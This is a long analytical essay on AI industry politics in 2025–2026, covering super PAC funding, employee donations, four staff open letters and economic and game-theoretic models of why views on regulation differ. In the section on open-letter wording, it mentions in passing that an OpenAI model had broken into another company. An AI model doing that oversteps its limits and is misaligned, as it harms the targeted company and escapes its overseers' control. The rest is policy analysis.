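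Venture investors also shifted, though less dramatically. In November 2026, the National Venture Capital Association's policy page, *Artificial Intelligence*, called for a national strategy that "addresses frontier model safety" and for "targeted federal preemption where appropriate", meaning that federal law would override state law on some points. This is much narrower than a ten-year ban on every state rule. The association's members have a lot at stake either way, since AI attracted 64.5% of US venture investment by value in 2025. Ron Conway, a venture investor and major Democratic donor, said through a spokesman in mid-October that he would not give again to Leading the Future, the largest political committee opposing state AI laws.

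After the November elections, Leading the Future said it would continue spending in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that anyone serious about passing regulation needed a broad coalition, because a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate.

### Who paid for the AI super PACs

Donations are easier to compare than speeches or survey answers because the Federal Election Commission (FEC) records them in dollars for founders, investors and staff. For the 2026 elections, AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

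Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, raised $125 million, according to FEC records cited in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The Los Angeles Times counted $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, and $100 million linked to a venture firm with a large stake in OpenAI, which the other reports identify as Andreessen Horowitz. These two sums add up to the full $125 million, but Conway and Lonsdale also gave, so the other donors' share must be small or one of the totals must be slightly out of date. Either way, about four-fifths of the money came from one firm and its founders.

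The committee told AP that it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to lead. Its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, opposes state regulation and has urged Congress to adopt a White House plan that would override state rules, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

The main rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter oversight. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the network raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, and that Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC on the same side. Investors also backed this side. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged $3.5 million to help Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

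NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* carried a wire report with both networks' results after the November vote.

| Network | Largest named donors | Raised | Spent | Candidates backed | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; the Brockmans | $125 million | at least $54 million | 48 | 41 |
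| Public First | Anthropic | $80 million | more than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

(Two of Leading the Future's races had no declared winner when the report appeared.)

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate (85% against 59%) doesn't show that its message was more popular. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed FEC records and found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

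Bores, who wrote an AI law, lost the Democratic primary in June, and his defeat became the best-known example of AI money in politics. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million for him, so spending alone can't explain the result.

The advertisements did not test voters' opinions of AI either. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) described Leading the Future's strategy as talking about whatever matters to local voters, even if that meant leaving out AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) found one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

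Some of the candidates who benefited didn't adopt the donors' policy. The Utah Democrat, Ben McAdams, called for federal guardrails on AI. Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship after the network spent over $2 million on advertisements for him, publicly supported state AI regulation. The donors may have been buying access to future legislators rather than their agreement, and that access would still be useful if the donors ever needed to block a bill.

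Other donations by the same people are harder to connect to AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and that the Brockmans contributed $50 million. Half of the Brockmans' total matches their gift to Leading the Future, and the rest matches the $25 million they gave in 2025 to a super PAC supporting Donald Trump. Musk put more than $445 million into the elections, over eight times what Leading the Future spent, but that sum is just as hard to connect to his view of AI regulation.

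Meta, by contrast, had announced $65 million by February 2026 for two committees of its own to spend on state elections. State legislators write the laws that companies want Congress to override.

### What AI company staff gave

Staff at the frontier companies gave mostly to the other side. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* analysed FEC records to the end of March 2026 and found 302 donations by Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000, and 162 by OpenAI employees, worth more than $300,000. (Transformer discloses that employees of its main funder, Coefficient Giving, gave to the same candidates.) Anthropic employees gave the most to Bores ($186,000) and Scott Wiener (more than $110,000). Wiener led the effort to pass California's law and won a seat in Congress in November.

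Brockman's committee was spending millions to defeat the candidate Bores. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that the top donors among Brockman's employees at OpenAI gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. After employees protested, Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million to Leading the Future.

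*OpenAI Employees Dropped More Than $296K on Democrats While Republicans Got Nothing*, an article in the conservative Western Journal, covers donations from April to June 2026.

| Employer | Total from staff | To Democrats | To Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1,616,000 | 69% | 13% |
| Google | $608,000 | 72% | 2% |
| OpenAI | $296,000 | 100% | 0% |
| Meta | $245,000 | over 65% | 22% |
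| xAI | $1,641 | 63% | 37% |

A few people account for much of this money. Daniel Ziegler, a researcher at Anthropic, gave $500,000 to DreamNYC, a super PAC supporting Bores. His gift was 31% of Anthropic's total for the quarter. One gift of $200,000 to the same committee was about two-thirds of OpenAI's total. The remaining gifts from OpenAI's staff totaled less than $100,000.

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had given about $3.1 million by the end of June, a total that adds Transformer's figures to those for the following quarter. Andreessen and Horowitz alone gave more than 35 times as much over the cycle.

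### What employer-coded records miss

Donors to US campaigns state their employer and occupation, and analysts add up the gifts under each company's name. Some gifts are listed under the wrong company, such as $17,500 that Transformer found under OpenAI from someone who had left for Anthropic in 2024. The records also leave out many small donors, because the FEC lists individual donors only once their gifts total at least $200.

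Donation totals by employer don't separate researchers from other staff. Anthropic's total includes lawyers as well as machine-learning researchers, and the totals for Google and Meta cover all of their staff, including people who have never worked on AI. A founder's donations can also be counted with those of his company's staff. If an analyst coded Brockman's $25 million to Leading the Future as a gift from an OpenAI employee, OpenAI's staff would appear overwhelmingly opposed to state AI laws.

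Donation totals by party are a poor guide to donors' opinions on AI. Donations in the Bores primary are more informative, because all the candidates were Democrats and party loyalty can't explain the choice between them, though some donors may have given because they knew Bores personally.

The size of a campaign gift is just as hard to interpret. A person may give a candidate at most $3,500 per election, and the median gift from Anthropic's staff was $3,500, so at least half of their gifts were at the legal limit. Gift size therefore doesn't distinguish an employee who cared intensely from a rich one who cared a little. Gifts to super PACs have no such limit, but few people can afford to give $500,000.

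Most employees don't appear in the records. Anthropic's donors gave an average of just over $12,500 each by the end of March, so there were only about 70 of them. The other employees may agree with the donors, disagree, or never give to politicians. Some may have given to nonprofits that don't disclose their donors, and both networks include such nonprofits. US law also bars foreign citizens from donating unless they are permanent residents, so a researcher on a work visa can have strong views on AI regulation and not appear in these data.

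## What employees of AI companies have asked for in open letters

Open letters are free to sign, and foreign citizens can sign them as easily as Americans, so the letters include some employees who don't appear in donation records. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, described a US-supported effort as "existential" from the point of view of "a foreign national", according to akrolsmir's copy of the comments.

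Employees have addressed four well-known letters to different audiences. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is addressed to AI companies, a statement on the safety bill SB 1047 to California's governor, *We Will Not Be Divided* to the leaders of Google and OpenAI, and *Pacing the Frontier* to the US government.

| Letter | Date | Request | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn* | 4 June 2024 | Let staff speak about risks | 13 (5 current and 8 former employees) |
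| Statement on SB 1047 | 9 September 2024 | Sign the bill into law | About 120 current and former employees |
| *We Will Not Be Divided* | Late February 2026 | Refuse two military uses of AI | 787 current employees by early March |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 28 July 2026 | Support work on tools for slowing AI development | 1,134 current employees on the first day |

### Freedom to speak about risks

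*A Right to Warn* argued that as long as governments could not oversee AI companies effectively, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. It said the companies knew much more than anyone else about what their systems could do, how well the safeguards worked and how likely various harms were. The 13 signers wrote that companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. They also thought that companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that special corporate governance structures would not overcome these incentives.

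Confidentiality agreements often prevented employees from raising concerns with anyone outside the company. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the dangers that worried the signers were not yet regulated. If that is right, a safety law could help whistleblowers even if it didn't mention them, because a company that ignored the danger would then be breaking the law.

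The signers asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company would not use non-disparagement agreements, in which employees promise not to criticise their employer in public, to stop criticism about risks. Nor would it punish such criticism by withholding shares or other benefits that an employee had already earned.
2. It would give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
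3. It would support open criticism and let employees raise concerns in public, provided they protected trade secrets.
4. It would not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other methods had failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding, because it asks a company to protect people who publish its confidential information. The signers accepted that employees should first use an anonymous channel like the one described in the second principle, if an adequate one existed. They didn't say who would judge whether it was adequate, and an employee and an employer could easily disagree about that.

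The signers addressed all of these demands to companies, not legislators. They complained about weak government oversight but did not ask for a law or describe what good oversight would look like. The letter is therefore direct evidence that they didn't trust companies to disclose risks voluntarily, but only indirect evidence of their views on regulation.

Six of the 13 signers were anonymous, and the letter contains no explanation of how anyone verified their identities. Four of the five current employees withheld their names, compared with two of the eight former employees. Those four current employees all worked at OpenAI, and the fifth, Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind. This is what one would expect if current employees had more to lose, but the sample is small. If anonymity were unrelated to employment status, at least four of the six anonymous signers would still be current employees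 about one time in twelve.

Eleven of the signers were current or former OpenAI employees, so the letter is a poor guide to opinion at other companies. It showed that a few well-informed people thought the problem serious enough to organise over. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it from outside the companies.

### Support for a particular bill

Three months later, a larger group asked for a specific law, SB 1047, the California bill that Ng, LeCun and Li opposed. It would have applied to developers of AI models costing over $100 million and protected employees who warned of risks. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, according to its sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024).

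Around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta supported the bill in a statement on 9 September, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain and help people attack critical infrastructure. They called it "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test such models. The bill's whistleblower protections would have legally required companies to do part of what *A Right to Warn* asked.

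Of the four letters, this one is the best evidence that some employees wanted regulation. The bill's text was public and the legislature had finished with it, so signers knew what they were supporting. At least 37 of them, nearly a third of the group, worked for companies that officially opposed the bill, so loyalty to their employer is unlikely to explain their signatures.

The employees who signed the statement also disagreed with some venture investors about the bill. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* lists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among its opponents. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Elon Musk supported the bill, while the Democratic members of Congress Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren urged Newsom to veto it, so the division wasn't simply between staff and the wealthy. According to Tech.co, one of Lofgren's complaints was that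 technology experts had not informed the bill. The employees' statement shows that some people with relevant expertise supported the bill, though not that experts had informed it.

Even support for a particular bill doesn't show a signer's reasons. In a separate letter, *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, researchers told Governor Newsom that they had "differing views about the bill and the risks it would address" and agreed only that he should sign it. Their support therefore doesn't show what kind of regulation they prefer.

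The number of signatures does not show how common support was. About 120 people signed, a small number compared with the companies' combined workforce, and some of them had already left. Worry about weak regulation was common among the AI experts who replied to a Pew Research Center survey conducted at the same time. The statement adds evidence that some company staff were willing to support a particular bill to strengthen regulation.

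### Refusing two military uses

In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI wrote an open letter about a government demand. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for weapons that kill without human oversight. According to the letter, excerpted in The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI*, the Pentagon had threatened to force Anthropic to comply under the Defense Production Act and to label it a "supply chain risk".

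*We Will Not Be Divided* said that the Pentagon was trying to get the same permission from Google and OpenAI. It asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing, according to Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The letter said the government was using each company's fear that the other would give in, and that this would work only "if none of us know where the others stand".

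On 27 February, the letter had 176 signers from Google and 47 from OpenAI (Lee, 2026). The New American counted 691 from Google and 96 from OpenAI in early March, and the total was nearly 900 by 10 March (Fortune, 2026). Lee wrote that current and former employees could sign, but Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that the first 450 or so signers were all current employees whose status the organisers had verified. About half of them withheld their names. The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group.

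The signers of this letter opposed something the government wanted from AI companies, but they could also have wanted the government to regulate those companies strictly, so the letter doesn't fit on a scale from less regulation to more. Their request is in line with the answers Zhang and colleagues received in 2019, when respondents put little trust in the US military and often opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons. However, the 2026 signers weren't a random sample, and many were probably not researchers.

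More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote privately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for the same limits, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Employees of rival companies, acting in a personal capacity, signed a court filing in support of Anthropic. Adding up the numbers for these three actions would count some people more than once, since anyone who cared enough to sign one had reason to sign the others.

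### The ability to slow down

According to *Pacing the Frontier*, leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. The signers wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools".

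The signers asked for something closer to the ability to slow AI development, and did not ask anyone to slow down now. Many readers could have missed this because news reports were often less precise than the letter. In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) wrote that the signers had urged the government to slow the pace of AI development, but quoted the actual request in the next sentence.

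All 1,134 first-day signers worked at companies that build frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). In akrolsmir's copy of the list, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from smaller employers or other technology companies. The list had 867 named and 267 anonymous signers, though a few of the named signers appear under a first name or a nickname. One of them is the OpenAI employee known online as roon, who said in a post quoted by thezvi that the organisers had preferred the nickname to the real name on the form. The statement has no explanation of how the organisers verified signatures.

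Nanda signed again, as did Daniel Ziegler, who had signed *A Right to Warn* as a former OpenAI employee and now works at Anthropic. Unusually for an employee letter, company leaders also signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, four of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. By 2 August, Willison had also found the name of Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence on the list. Several of these people are both researchers and founders, so the letter can't show how the views of staff differ from those of founders.

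The letter is also poor evidence of dissent. Axios reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so a junior employee at either company could sign it without contradicting management. Signers at Meta and Google had less reassurance, since Meta declined to comment on the day and Google did not immediately respond to Gold's questions.

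The difference may help explain why a smaller share of signers hid their names. About 24% of the first-day signers were anonymous, compared with about half for the letter on military use and six of 13 for *A Right to Warn*. The comparison is rough because the letters also differed in subject and in whom they might anger.

#### What the signers wrote beside their names

Seventy of the first-day signers, about 6% of the total, added a public comment. That is too small a share to tell how common each view was, but the comments show how much people who sign the same text can disagree.

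Some employees wanted much more than the letter requested. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. David Clyde, who works on training OpenAI's models, feared any path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic asked for binding regulation now because she thought voluntary commitments were not enough.

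Others signed with reservations. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary, and wanted it designed before a crisis for that reason. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a badly planned attempt could do more harm than good. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive. Joseph Krisciunas, also of OpenAI, called his support "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he firmly opposed regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates.

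The signers also meant different things by slowing down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* observed that signing the statement didn't mean they agreed with each other. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down meant moving more of the industry's resources into safety, not a slower pace of research, which is close to the request for more safety research that most of AI Impacts' respondents supported. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to start with stronger transparency rules in the United States, and Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, insisted that the country should keep its lead.

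The signers may have shared a mood more than a policy position. David Krueger, one of the researchers behind the interviews on automating AI research, guessed in an interview with Nolan that many had signed out of "a general sense of uneasiness" that had several causes. Struckman and Kupiec found much the same among signers of the 2023 pause letter.

### Signatures as a share of staff

For each company, the AI researcher Andrew Trask divided the number of signers of *Pacing the Frontier* by the number of employees on LinkedIn on 28 July 2026. His figures, which thezvi quoted, can be compared with those for *We Will Not Be Divided*, the letter on military use. The table takes that letter's counts from The New American. Google's total headcount comes from Lee and is for mid-2025.

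| Employer | Staff | Signed *We Will Not Be Divided* | Signed *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | – | 546 (9.8%) |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 96 (0.9%) | 350 (3.3%) |
| Google, all staff | about 187,000 | 691 (0.4%) | 199 (0.1%) |
| Google DeepMind, if every Google signer worked there | 10,219 | 691 (6.8%) | 199 (1.9%) |

Google's share depends almost entirely on the denominator. Trask divided the number of Google signers by the number of DeepMind staff, but some signers work elsewhere in Google, including a security officer for Google Cloud, so the resulting 1.9% is too high for DeepMind. The denominator for the 0.1% figure includes very many people who have nothing to do with AI.

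The other shares are rough too. LinkedIn profiles can be out of date, and Trask counted signers by searching the letter's website for each company's name. His counts are slightly higher than akrolsmir's from the same day, but using akrolsmir's would lower Anthropic's share only to 9.6%. OpenAI probably had fewer employees in March than in July. If it had half as many, the share who signed the letter on military use would be 1.8% instead of 0.9%.

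None of these figures is a share of researchers. If half of Anthropic's staff were technical and all of its signers were among them, about 20% of technical staff would have signed, twice the share for all staff. The true figure would be lower because some signers were recruiters or salespeople.

About three and a half times as many Google employees signed the letter on military use as signed the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. At OpenAI, the ratio was roughly reversed. This suggests that signatures don't simply measure how worried employees were about AI. Employees at the two companies may have cared about different issues, but OpenAI's support for *Pacing the Frontier* may also have made signing easier, and the organisers may have had better contacts there. The letter already had more than 1,100 signatures when it was announced, so the organisers must have approached many people privately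 beforehand.

### Why not signing is not opposition

A survey respondent can answer "no", but someone who disagrees with a letter can only leave it unsigned, as can someone who never saw it. The worst-case limits for survey nonresponse apply here too, with *r* now the share of staff who signed. Everyone who signs a letter counts as agreeing, so *p* = 1 and the limits become:

*r* ≤ share of staff who agree ≤ 1

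The share of Anthropic employees who agreed with *Pacing the Frontier* could be anywhere from 9.8% to 100%, and the lower limit assumes that every signer agreed with the text.

To narrow this range, one would need to know two more things. Let *a* be the share of staff who saw the letter in time, *q* the share of those who agreed with it, and *w* the share of the people who saw it and agreed who were also willing to sign. The share who signed is then:

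*s* = *a* × *q* × *w*

If 80% of Anthropic's staff saw the letter and half of those who agreed signed it, about 25% agreed (0.098 ÷ 0.4). If only half saw it and one in five of those who agreed signed, about 98% agreed (0.098 ÷ 0.1). Both sets of assumptions are plausible, and no one has published figures that would decide between them. For the same reason, Anthropic's staff may not have agreed three times as often as OpenAI's, even though the share who signed was three times as high. They may have been more willing to sign because their chief executive had signed.

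Employees who agree with a letter may still decline to sign it because they dislike public statements, worry about their visa, or think their manager would disapprove. Others may decline because they find the letter too weak, so some who didn't sign could be more worried than those who did.

### Why careful wording gathers signatures

Each additional claim in a letter gives someone a reason not to sign. If 80% of employees accepted each claim independently of the others, 80% would agree with a letter that made one claim, 51% with a letter that made three (0.8³), and 33% with a letter that made five (0.8⁵). The actual loss is smaller because people who accept one claim about AI risk are more likely to accept others.

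*Pacing the Frontier* avoids several such claims. thezvi praised it for separating preparation from action, for replacing "pause" with "pacing", and for not spelling out the worst dangers. People who want to stop AI development immediately can sign it, as can people who expect that slowing down will never be necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, objected to this broad wording. He thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean today's security failures, while many signers meant the end of human control.

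thezvi's answer was that the ambiguity was deliberate and won more signers. He is probably right about that, but Soares's objection matters for anyone using the letter as evidence of opinion. The total shows how many people accepted the mildest reading of the text, and it can't show how many held a stronger view. Jacob Coxon of Anthropic was one of the signers in July. In September, he resigned and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives", according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). His July signature looked the same as that of a colleague who thought the current pace was safe.

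Wording may not be the only reason *Pacing the Frontier* drew more than 1,100 signatures, compared with about 120 for SB 1047. Encode AI, one of the two nonprofits that helped organise the July letter, had co-sponsored SB 1047 under its former name, Encode Justice, so it had experience of asking for both kinds of support. But by 2026 the companies had also grown a great deal, an OpenAI model had just broken into another company, and two of the largest employers supported the letter instead of opposing it, any of which could have raised the number.

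*We Will Not Be Divided* also shows that a specific request can be popular. It asked two companies to refuse two specific uses of AI, and nearly 900 people signed it in under two weeks. Signers only had to agree that both uses were wrong, whereas someone who shares the purpose of a bill like SB 1047 can still object to its cost thresholds, testing duties or liability rules.

A frontier company could learn much more about its staff's views from an anonymous ballot. If the ballot listed several policies, from a reporting requirement to an immediate pause, and let employees reject any of them, it would show how many share Coxon's view, how many share Song's, and how many agree with neither.

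## Why the views differ: money, competition, knowledge and who gets heard

Many of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* own shares in their employers, and a slowdown could make those shares less valuable. Their decision to sign is hard to reconcile with the most common explanation for founders' opposition to regulation, which is that founders would lose money. Founders' values, and perhaps the experience of running a company, also play a part. Three other explanations need testing alongside money: competition between companies, differences in knowledge, and the tendency to treat a few prominent speakers as representative of a whole group.

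### Money

Suppose a rule would cost a company a share *c* of its value and lower the chance of a disaster by Δ*p*. Someone who owns shares worth *S* loses *cS* if the rule passes. Let *H* be that person's own loss from the disaster, expressed in money. A purely self-interested shareholder then opposes the rule when

*cS* > Δ*p* × *H*

The stake at which a person is indifferent is Δ*p* × *H* ÷ *c*. As an illustration, take a rule that costs 5% of the company's value and makes the disaster one percentage point less likely, and set *H* at $5 million. The rule is worth $50,000 to this person, and 5% of $1 million is also $50,000, so the break-even stake is $1 million. Other assumptions give very different stakes, still with *H* at $5 million:

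| Cost of the rule to the company | Disaster 0.1 points less likely | 1 point less likely | 5 points less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of its value | $5 million | $50 million | $250 million |
| 1% | $500,000 | $5 million | $25 million |
| 5% | $100,000 | $1 million | $5 million |

People with larger stakes than these should oppose the rule, and people with smaller ones should support it.

Many employees of the best-known frontier companies own more than $1 million in shares. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). That October, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion in shares, an average of about $11 million each, and roughly 75 sold the maximum of $30 million, according to Mint's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket*. OpenAI bought back about $7 billion more in August 2026, as Mint's *OpenAI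 lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO* reports.

Anthropic's staff have become richer still. In 2025, the company let each of them sell up to $2 million in shares at a valuation of $61.5 billion (The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*). By February 2026, it was arranging a sale of up to $6 billion at a valuation of about $350 billion (The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*). When its shares began trading in November, the offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates that nearly every employee became a millionaire, up to 2,800 had more than $10 million, and 600 had more than $100 million.

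The model predicts that nearly all of these people would oppose a rule that cost 5% of their company's value and lowered the risk by one point. Yet almost 10% of Anthropic's staff signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day, a larger share than at OpenAI or Google, and OpenAI's top staff donors backed Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law. This is compatible with the model, because rich employees can still gain from cheap rules. The letter's signers asked only for tools, and the New York law mostly requires reports. A reporting rule that cost 0.1% of a company's value would cost someone with $10 million in shares $10,000, but would be worth $50,000 to that person if it lowered the risk by a point. The model doesn't explain as easily why an OpenAI employee wrote that the world might soon need an indefinite ban on AI development.

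The rise in Anthropic's value is a better test of whether money determines people's views. Between March 2025 and November 2026 the company's valuation grew about 24-fold, though each share gained less because the company issued new ones. If money determined views, long-serving employees should have turned against regulation as their stakes grew. Nobody surveyed them before and after, but in early 2026 Anthropic's staff gave more to Bores and Scott Wiener, the legislators behind New York's and California's safety laws, than to any other candidate.

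OpenAI's rules for share sales would allow a cleaner comparison. The company made employees wait two years before selling, so someone who joined just over two years before the October 2025 sale could sell up to $30 million of shares, while a colleague who joined a month later could not sell any. The two would have similar jobs and probably similar values, but after selling, the first could have much less to lose from regulation. If money affects policy views, those who sold should be more supportive of costly rules than those who could not. The groups would be small, so the comparison could detect only a large effect.

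#### Founders with billions at stake

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Dario Amodei held about 240.6 million Anthropic shares before the offering, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. He sold only 1.4% of them. A rule that cost Anthropic 5% of its value would cost him about $1 billion. With *H* at $5 million, the model predicts that he would oppose the rule even if it prevented an otherwise certain disaster. But Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium on state laws, as Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* recounts, and later asked for mandatory safety tests.

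Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*. The model still fails after accounting for this pledge, because the remaining fifth of Amodei's stake is worth about $4 billion, and 5% of that is $200 million.

The prediction is absurd partly because the model leaves his shares intact after the disaster. If the disaster also destroyed the company, he would lose *H* + *S*, and he would oppose the rule when

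*cS* > Δ*p* × (*H* + *S*)

For a founder with billions at stake, *H* hardly matters, so the condition is roughly *c* > Δ*p*. Such a founder should oppose a rule only if it reduces the company's value by more percent than it reduces the risk in percentage points. Two founders with similar fortunes could disagree just because they estimate the risk differently. Greg Brockman, who told a court that he held about $30 billion of OpenAI equity, helped fund the campaign against state AI laws, while Amodei gave to the other side.

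The model also leaves out concern for other people. Suppose a disaster would cost each of the world's 8 billion people $5 million, and a founder counts a stranger's loss at one-millionth of her own. The strangers' losses would still add $40 billion to *H* (8 billion × $5 million ÷ 1 million). In the original model, the break-even stake for the 5% rule would rise from $1 million to about $8 billion. Even very slight altruism can therefore outweigh most employees' shares, if those employees believe the disaster is possible and the rule would help.

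Amodei's critics think instead that he wants to shut out competitors. In the model, this would make *c* negative, because a rule that hurt rivals more than Anthropic could raise the value of his shares. That motive is possible, but anyone who attributes founders' opposition to the cost of rules and their support to the cost to rivals can explain any position they take. The charge would be more convincing if Amodei favoured only rules that spared Anthropic, but the mandatory tests he proposed would apply to its models too, though they could still hinder developers of powerful open-weight models.

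Share ownership alone doesn't explain Sam Altman's views. He has said that he owns no shares in OpenAI, yet he was a leading proponent of faster development. He may expect to receive shares later, or care about the company's success for other reasons.

Money could also affect policy views indirectly, by changing what people believe. Someone with $10 million in shares has a reason to find arguments for a low Δ*p* persuasive, and might then oppose a rule without thinking about the shares. Company experts trust AI companies more than academics do, which fits this idea, but the difference may only reflect who chooses to work at those companies.

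#### Why a few large winners matter so much to a venture fund

A venture fund has different incentives from an employee, because a few very large successes usually bring in most of its profit. For example, a fund might put $5 million into each of 20 companies, $100 million in all. If ten fail, nine return the money and one returns 50 times the investment, the fund gets back $295 million, including $250 million from a single company, and makes a profit of $195 million.

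If a rule halved the value of that company, the fund's profit would fall by 64%, to $70 million. If a rule bankrupted all nine middling companies, profit would fall by only 23%. The fund's managers commonly keep about a fifth of the profit, so their own income would fall too. They should therefore object most to rules that slow down the fastest-growing companies, such as a cap on the size of models or a long wait for approval.

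But nobody knows at the start which company will succeed. If compliance costs put one start-up in ten out of business at random, they would also have a one-in-ten chance of eliminating the future winner. Andreessen Horowitz's concern about small companies is therefore compatible with its financial interest, even though most small companies contribute little to a fund's returns.

If one of the 20 companies caused a disaster, the fund would lose only the $5 million it had invested, and others would bear the rest of the damage. A rule that made both huge success and disaster less likely would therefore look worse to the fund than to the public. This argument is weaker for a disaster that damaged every company in the portfolio or led to much harsher laws.

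An investor's particular holdings may matter as much as general financial incentives. Andreessen Horowitz owns a large stake in OpenAI and paid for most of the super PAC that Brockman also funded. Chris Larsen invested in Anthropic and backed Bores, whom Anthropic's political network also backed. Both investors' politics match their holdings, but Larsen could have invested in Anthropic because he already agreed with it.

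### Competition

A company can resist a limit that applies only to itself and still sincerely want the same limit for everyone. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to limit their AI development or race ahead. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's listed first.

| | B limits itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

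If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each. If both had held back, they would have got 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose a government imposes a fine of slightly more than 1 on any company that races. A company that races would then get less than 3 if its rival holds back, and less than 0 if its rival races too. Both companies would do better to hold back, and each would end up with 3 instead of 1. Their leaders can therefore lobby for the fine even if they aren't willing to stop first.

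Axios used the prisoner's dilemma to explain *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signers wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. In June 2026, Anthropic had become the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the company's filing for its share offering as taking a similar position. On his reading, Anthropic accepts outside evaluators inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will take further steps to pace development only if the whole industry does. In his summary, Anthropic also says in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve its own AI.

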